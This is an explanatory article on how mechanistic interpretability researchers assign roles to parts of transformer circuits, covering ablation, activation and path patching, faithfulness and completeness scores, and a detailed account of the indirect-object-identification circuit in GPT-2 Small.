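# How researchers work out what the parts of a discovered neural circuit do

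## What a circuit is and how its parts are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Training sets the network's internal numbers automatically without explaining how they work, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Much of this research on language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text, concerns circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, meaning a limited set of its parts and the connections between them, that accounts for much of the model's performance on one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a subject. Researchers can now find circuits by hand or by algorithm. Determining what each part of a circuit does is a separate task, for which they use a small number of experimental methods.

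### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers affecting one another only through what they add to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix that yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits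 into probabilities.

Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. What a head does is move information from one token position to another. If x_j stands for the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The model computes these shares by matching a "query" vector from position i against a "key" vector from each position it can attend to. The weight matrices W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, so they determine where the head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it writes as a result. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this separation, if a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind"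 and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it writes on reading "keep" is the same in both cases. A description of a head therefore has to cover both where it attends and what it writes, and each needs its own evidence.

The MLP processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analyzed and said they had had much less success in understanding them.

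Because the components' outputs are added together, every later component can read what an earlier one writes. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. An edge into an attention head may affect which positions the head attends to or what it copies from them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 that has been the field's standard model to study.

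Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divided five models in two ways. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 when they were single MLP neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used features as nodes instead. Features are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network picks out, and each tends to stand for one concept.

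### Mattering, carrying, computing

If a model stops getting the answer right when a researcher disables an attention head, the head evidently matters, but this doesn't show what information it carries or what it computes with that information. The information might be a person's name, the name's position in the sentence, or the fact that the name occurs twice. The head could copy the information, compare it with something else, or use it to make an answer less likely.

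Circuit discovery identifies only which parts matter. In the usual workflow, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide what counts as a node. They then test nodes and edges repeatedly, removing as many as they can without spoiling the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm automates the removal but leaves the researcher to explain the remaining nodes afterwards. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also separates finding the parts from explaining them. One track scores methods that locate important components and connections. The other scores methods that find where inside a hidden vector the model keeps a particular variable. This second track has a stricter standard, requiring that changing the variable in the proposed algorithm have the same effect as changing the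 matching part of the model.

Li and Subramani found that a circuit can matter for a task without being specific to it. They extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For most tasks, disabling the task's circuit hurt accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size and make-up, which is the usual evidence that a circuit is real. But disabling the circuits for other tasks hurt accuracy almost as much. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. A part can be indispensable for addition because nearly everything the model does passes through it, in which case "adds numbers" would be the wrong label. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, with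 gaps of 27 to 29 points, but they were too specific to individual prompts. Only about 4 to 5 per cent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the prompts for the same task.

### Removing parts and scoring what is left

Any such test needs a measure of how well the model does the task. The most common is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide to the methods in this section, recommends computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that promotes city names in general.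 The logit difference also suits transformers because their components' outputs are added together. A component that writes one extra logit in favour of "Rome" adds about 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, whereas a boost of 2 logits can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

The metric rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If the model strongly favours "Paris" at the outset, crude damage that flattens all its predictions will therefore look like progress towards "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

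Researchers remove, or ablate, a component by overwriting its output while the rest of the model runs as usual. Ablation has three main forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling replaces it with the component's output on a different prompt.

Replacing a component's output with zero can be misleading because zero usually has no special meaning in the model. Later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, so a bad result may show only that the replacement broke the model. An average is closer to normal, but not always close enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a value the pair never takes. Resampling avoids this problem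 because it inserts only values that the component actually takes.

The three forms also delete different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean ablation and resampling remove what varies across the chosen prompts and leave what is constant. They show the effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The program uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only to carry each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge looks useless, whereas zero ablation removes them and the edge looks essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, which no experiment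 can decide.

Researchers therefore differ in which method they use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models with unusually few connections, reports the existing objections to mean ablation but uses it anyway. In the study's early experiments, patching in activations from other prompts made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were less complete and unsatisfying on inspection.

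With a metric and a form of ablation in hand, researchers can score a whole circuit. The usual score is faithfulness. Marks and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the whole model, m(C) is the average when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) is the average when everything is ablated. If the whole model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the whole model.

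A score above 1 is a warning that the parts outside the circuit, on balance, reduced the model's preference for the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence that scored 3.48, which means it was far more decisive alone than inside the full model. A score near 1 can also be an accident, if the search left out some parts that raise that preference and others that lower it by about the same amount. The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small whose discoverers had reported 87 per cent. They got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent by ablating edges instead of whole nodes, replacing mean ablation with resampling, or ablating at every token position.

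Researchers test completeness the opposite way, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, which should then fail. Under the convention in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. A circuit can be faithful without being complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small circuits that reproduce the model's prediction, yet ablating them leaves much of the probability of the right word, so other pathways must support the same word. Neither score depends on the labels given to the circuit's nodes, so a circuit could score perfectly on both even if every label were wrong.

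### Activation patching, step by step

Resampling with a carefully chosen second prompt is more than a way of deleting things. Researchers then call it activation patching, and it is the workhorse of the field. Heimersheim and Nanda's example concerns how a model recalls where a landmark is:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in".
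2. Run the model on one prompt and save the outputs of its components.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but at one chosen component overwrite the output with the saved one. All later layers carry on from the altered value.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" with that of the undisturbed run.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The procedure works in two directions. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and shows which replacements break the right answer. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and shows which replacements bring the right answer back. (Path patching, a refinement, changes only the signal that travels along chosen edges.)

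Marks and colleagues write the effect of noising as a formula, under a name they take from the statistics of cause and effect:

indirect effect = m(clean prompt, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean prompt)

In their example the clean prompt is "The teacher", the corrupted prompt is "The teachers", and the metric m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If overwriting the neuron a raises m sharply, the neuron strongly influences the choice of verb for this pair of prompts.

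The choice of prompt pair determines what patching can reveal. Patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model registers the language of the prompt. If both prompts name the Colosseum, but one is about its city and the other about its country, patching finds the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Comparing results across pairs can therefore show what information a component carries, as well as whether it matters. If a component has an effect when the landmark changes but not when only the language changes, it carries information about the landmark, though this doesn't show how the component uses that information.

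### When two heads feed one answer

Noising and denoising differ in more than direction, and the difference has often misled people. Suppose that two heads, A and B, feed a later component C, and that C adds 4 to the logit difference when it gets the input it needs and nothing otherwise. The clean run has a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted run has 0. The table gives the logit difference after each patch for three ways C might combine its inputs.

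| How C uses A and B | Noise A only | Noise A and B | Denoise A only | Denoise A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Each contributes 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the OR case, noising head A changes nothing, because B still delivers the clean signal. Noising B alone changes nothing either, so a researcher might conclude that neither head matters, although together they account for all 4 logits. Denoising A alone restores all 4. In the AND case, noising A removes the whole effect, because C cannot work with B alone, but denoising A in the corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. Noising and denoising agree only when the heads' contributions add up.

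Noising thus tests whether a component is necessary while everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. A component can be either one without being the other. A component that restores the answer on its own may just be the last step in the computation, as a second invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Denoising them one at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the results of all the earlier steps.

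Philosophers of causation illustrate the OR case with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle that either rock would have shattered. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so by a simple counterfactual test neither throw was a cause. Mueller argues that methods which ablate components one at a time will miss redundant causes in the same way. Testing every combination is infeasible because GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets. He recommends using both directions instead, which requires less computation. He also grants that effects in networks usually add, in which case removing any contributor has some effect. In 2024 he knew of no proven case in a large language model of components that were redundant while all of them were active. A related problem was already well attested, self-repair, in which a later component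 compensates for a missing one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in GPT-2 Small. Most search algorithms use only noising, so at an OR junction they keep at most one edge, and which one may depend on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues ran three algorithms with both noising and denoising. They classified an edge as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and addition if both did. The effects of removing edges largely matched these labels. Removing one edge of an OR group changed little, and removing one edge of an AND group did about as much harm as removing two. However, if one search keeps many more edges than the other, the method misclassifies additive edges.

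They also compared the junctions with the roles that earlier researchers had given the heads of one circuit. The inputs to an OR junction came almost exclusively from heads with the same role, and the inputs to an AND junction typically came from heads with different roles. This is some independent support for the roles, because the sorting procedure doesn't use them. But it supports the grouping of the heads more than the descriptions of their roles. Heads that can stand in for each other presumably do the same thing, and the pattern would be the same even if researchers had misdescribed what the whole group does.

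### From clues to labels

The wording usually comes from observation. Researchers look at a component while the model runs normally and ask what it seems to be doing.

The obvious place to start with an attention head is its attention pattern, which records the positions it attends to. Li and Subramani found a head in Llama-3.2-3B that gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, so they classed it as an "attention sink". The pattern shows only half of what a head does, since two heads can attend to the same name while one promotes it and the other suppresses it.

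Projection onto the vocabulary shows which tokens a component's output would make more or less likely if it went straight to the model's output. Researchers compute this by multiplying the component's output by the last matrix the model applies. They can also apply the method to a head's weights, without a prompt, to see which tokens the head would promote for each token it might attend to. Elhage and colleagues summarized this information in a statistic for copying, which classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. They call the statistic strong evidence but not proof, because a head can pass the test and still lower the scores of some tokens when it attends to them. More generally, projection shows only a component's direct effect on the answer, so it may give unintelligible results for a head whose output redirects a later head.

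For neurons and features, researchers often collect the passages of text on which the unit is most active and name the common theme. This is slow. When Marks and colleagues annotated by hand a circuit for subject–verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like …"), they set a high threshold for inclusion to keep the job manageable, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. The resulting diagram is readable and the explanation plausible, but the circuit accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. The top passages also show only the unit's most extreme activations, and it may do something else at the moderate levels that are more typical.

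All of this evidence is correlational. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a point of grammar, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Labels can also be too specific, and looking at more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make the model more likely to output the names of countries. Researchers could not tell the two apart using a narrow set of questions.

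A label becomes testable once it predicts what an intervention will do. If a head is correctly labelled "copies the name it attends to", then changing the name at the attended position and patching only this head's output should shift the model's prediction towards the new name, and changing the verb should have almost no effect. If a component is labelled as steering another head, its effect should be measured on that head rather than on the answer token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an internal quantity as the metric in such cases, for instance how much attention the later head pays to the name.

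### What a comparison leaves out

A label that passes a test has been tested only on particular prompts and against a particular alternative. Patching traces only the differences between two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that deal with who the person is. It will not find the components that establish that the answer should be a country, even if they are essential, because they do the same thing in both runs.

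What patching reveals depends on how the prompt is corrupted. A common example in this literature is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". If the names are replaced with other names in the same pattern, patching traces where the model holds the identity of the names. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and patching traces the information about which of the two names is the recipient. If the second "John" is changed to "Alice", no name is repeated, so patching can reveal components sensitive to repetition. A head may seem important in one of these comparisons and unimportant in another. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues fix the corrupted version of every prompt in advance in the MIB benchmark. They say the corrupted version largely defines the task.

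As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ narrowly, which help show what a single component tracks, and confirming with a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. An average over such a range can hide failures on individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored the GPT-2 Small circuit prompt by prompt, it matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, and a few outlying scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

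## Choosing between two names: how 26 attention heads got their roles

The sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk is an example of a task called indirect object identification. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the giver and stops where the recipient's name belongs, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. Most comparable studies at the time either covered simple behaviours in small models or gave only a broad outline. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3 per cent of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56.

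A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice and answering with the one left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from 0. In the table, "John" is the repeated name, "Mary" is the recipient and "to" is the last word of the prompt.

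| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Copies the name it attends to into the answer |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, (0.10) | second "John" → first "John" | Signals that the word has occurred before, and where |
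| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, (5.8, 5.9) | second "John" → word after first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" → first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | varies | Takes over when the Name Movers are missing |

(The heads in brackets are ones that Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy", because their attention is less clear-cut.)

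For comparison, the researchers kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name is repeated in these prompts, so nothing indicates which one is the answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output on these prompts, because an average over the original prompts would still have contained the information that a name is repeated.

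### Path patching

If a researcher patches an early head in the ordinary way, every later head that reads its output changes too. The answer may then change because the head acts on the output directly, or because it redirects some other head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these apart. They choose one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure is:

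1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the comparison prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, replacing the sender's output with the one from step 2. Freeze every other head at its output from step 1, but let the MLPs recompute. Record the values that the receivers take.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen. Overwrite only the receivers, using the values from step 3, and let everything after them recompute.
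5. Compare the logit difference with that of the undisturbed model, and average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The freezing in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another attention head, but a "direct" effect may still pass through MLPs. In step 4, the effects of the change pass through the rest of the model as usual. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, point out that path patching changes a set of paths that share certain edges, rather than a single path. Their method isolates one complete path at a time and recovered the same circuit automatically.

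Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on. At each stage, path patching gave them a list of heads and the size of each head's effect, but they needed other evidence to say what the heads were doing.

### Heads that copy names

Patching the direct path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the final residual stream sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching the path from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. These five heads therefore contribute directly for or against the right answer, but this result doesn't show what determines their outputs.

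On average, the three helpful heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the recipient's name, so Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. They checked this in two ways. First, across 500 prompts, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). Second, they took the model's vector for a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Because this second check doesn't depend on where the head attends, it supports a general claim about copying. "Name Mover" is the best-supported label in the circuit.

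The two harmful heads attend to the same names as the Name Movers but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their weights reversed, they scored 98 per cent on the copying test, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these Negative Name Movers make the model's predictions less confident, so that its mistakes produce a lower loss in training. Later researchers replaced this guess for one of the two, head 10.7, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists as a "copy-suppression" head.

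### What steers the Name Movers

An earlier head could influence a Name Mover through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the Name Movers seemed simply to copy. They set the keys aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so the vector there probably contains little task-specific information. These are reasonable arguments rather than measurements. Using path patching with the queries as receivers, they found four heads with a clear effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is direct evidence for the label "S-Inhibition" (S stands for subject, the giver), since it measures the heads' effect on the attention they supposedly control.

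The label leaves open what the four heads write. They might pass on the name ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the name in that position"). In normal prompts these always go together, so Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that separate them:

- Replacing both names with random ones, in the same pattern, keeps the position and makes the name irrelevant.
- Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went …, John gave") keeps the repeated name and reverses its position.
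- Making Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went …, Mary gave") reverses both.

They also combined these changes. In each case they ran the altered prompt, saved the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads and patched them into the original prompt. The logit differences were:

| Name signal | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

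Reversing the name alone halves the model's preference for "Mary". Reversing the position alone makes it prefer "John". A simple sum fits all six numbers, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 when unchanged and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0. So the four heads carry both signals, and position matters more than twice as much as the other signal.

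"Position" was still a loose description. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the beginning of the sentence, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), which ruled out absolute position. They expected most of the signal to be about the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but said they had no complete answer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from almost entirely different prompts, preserving only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". This kept 93 per cent of the logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. The replacement would probably have removed information about the exact distance, so the signal seems closer to a yes-or-no answer about whether the repeated name came before "and".

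The S-Inhibition heads also seem to be a bottleneck. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task in GPT-2 Small and found three of these four. The threshold for sufficiency was 0.9, but no single head in the model scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. The jump at three heads suggests that the heads depend on one another. But contributions that merely add up could also produce a jump, because the study counts an answer as correct once the right name's logit is higher than the other name's.

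### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", yet they write information about the position of the first. They must be reading this information from what earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values found four earlier heads that supply it. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word just after the first.

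Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like induction heads, a known type that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. This requires an earlier head to have recorded, at B's position, that the previous word was A. Wang and colleagues searched for these earlier heads by path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9, and found 2.2 and 4.11.

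They then tested all these heads on 100 random tokens repeated once, a text with no names or grammar. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores for attending to the previous token. These six heads therefore show the same attention patterns outside the task. The fuzzy head 0.10 failed the test, though in ordinary web text it does attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name.

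In a further patching experiment, the researchers replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This caused at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. So these heads supply the position signal and almost none of the name signal.

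How the heads produce this output is mostly inferred. Wang and colleagues say that, for lack of time, they did not check from the weights that the Duplicate Token heads detect matching words or copy position information. "Induction" is an awkward label here because it describes what the Induction heads do elsewhere, which is to raise the logit of the next word in a repeated sequence. In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads use the Induction heads' output as a pointer, and the researchers did not investigate how. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) looked at what makes head 5.5 attend from the second "John" to "went" in one such sentence. The largest contributions came from a feature for names at "John" and a feature for "token followed a name" at "went", and editing these two features removed the attention pattern entirely. But the features match names in general rather than one particular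 name, and the word "and" also follows a name in such sentences, so they presumably aren't the whole reason the head picks out "went".

The explanation has two gaps. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", although they found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 contribute through the keys. They also left out the MLPs. The model can do the task without any one of them except the first, but when the researchers ablated all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit.

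### The heads that took over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, far less than expected if those heads write the answer. They repeated the path patching with the Name Movers ablated and found that other heads now wrote the recipient's name. The Negative Name Movers had weakened, and one of them, 10.7, had begun to raise the logit difference.

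Of the heads that compensated after the ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The name "Backup Name Mover" describes what these eight do as a group after an ablation better than it describes each head. In the undamaged model, only four of them behave like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. The compensation is an early example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

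### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads showed that a circuit can do the task well and still omit parts that the model would use. Wang and colleagues therefore scored their circuit in three ways. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is the same average for the circuit C alone.

A circuit is faithful if the gap between its score and the full model's is small. Here the gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the full model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87 per cent. The researchers described the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes, which is one reason Miller and colleagues could get such different scores for it.

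Completeness asks that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit should leave about the same performance as removing K from the whole model:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the three Name Movers, ablating them barely reduces the full model's performance. A circuit that lacked the backup heads would perform very badly without them, so its incompleteness score would be high. The earlier test, which ablated the whole circuit, is the special case in which K is all of C.

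The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes gave small scores. A greedy search, which adds whichever head increases the score most, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One such set is heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The sets mix heads from different classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The model and the circuit respond differently to these ablations, and the seven labels don't explain why.

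Minimality asks whether every head is needed. Because of the backups, removing one head from an otherwise intact circuit may change nothing. A head v therefore passes if there is some set K of other heads whose removal makes v matter:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

All 26 heads passed, with scores of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, but the scores vary widely. Without any S-Inhibition heads, the circuit has a logit difference of 0.24. Putting back 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01, but putting back 7.3 alone raises it only to 0.43. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each contribute 0.04. The score also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. Once 9.9 and 10.0 are gone, removing 9.6 increases the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so 9.6 passes as a Name Mover even though it made the answer worse in this test.

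Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup, negative or fuzzy heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes clearly showed that it was incomplete, though the greedy search damaged both circuits about equally. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later applied formal statistical tests to the 26-head circuit. It failed the minimality test because a few of its edges have no significant effect. It also failed an independence test, which checks whether the rest of the model has no remaining connection to the task once the circuit is removed.

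### Prompts on which the account fails

The seven labels have since become reference material. *ObserverBench* (2026) takes the three groups of name-moving heads as given to test predictions about ablating several heads at once. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an AI model reproduced the circuit from memory, with some heads wrong. However, the evidence for the labels comes from a narrow set of sentences, and several researchers have looked for sentences where the labels don't hold.

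Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of their own account. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the giver rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the rise. The prediction was correct, though the researchers admit that anyone could have found such sentences without the circuit. They also saw the S-Inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared the circuit with the full model on prompts of this kind. The Name Movers' attention shifted noticeably from its usual pattern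 in the full model, but by less than 0.1 in the isolated circuit. The circuit therefore doesn't accurately reproduce what the model does with these sentences, even though it contains those heads.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, stayed with ordinary prompts and looked for the worst cases. They ran the circuit on 1,000 prompts, each combined with 1,000 corrupted prompts that supplied the values for everything outside it. For each of the million pairs they computed the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. This measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 when they are identical.

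When the corrupted prompt kept the same place and object, the average divergence was 0.59 and the largest was 8.83. The circuit did badly on one prompt in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob" by a wide margin. When the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object, the average rose to 5.15 and the largest to 14.64. On a prompt about Sean giving Tiffany a basketball, the circuit's top answer was "them", and its third choice was "Daniel", a name found only in the corrupted prompt.

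This mixing is harsher than anything in the original evaluation, but it tests the labels fairly because, according to them, the heads find repeated names, suppress them and copy the remaining one, regardless of what John gives or where. The rise from 0.59 to 5.15 means that parts outside the circuit carry information about place and object that affects the prediction. Some of this information may affect how likely the model is to predict any name, rather than which name it predicts, since KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and not just the two names compared by the logit difference.

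Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace" were common among the failures, and suggested that some parts of the model become active only in romantic contexts. Their breakdown by object is evidence that results differ between objects, but the explanation is doubtful because "basketball" appears in four of the ten worst mixed pairs, and all four "kiss" cases among those ten use the same sentence about Erica and Justin.

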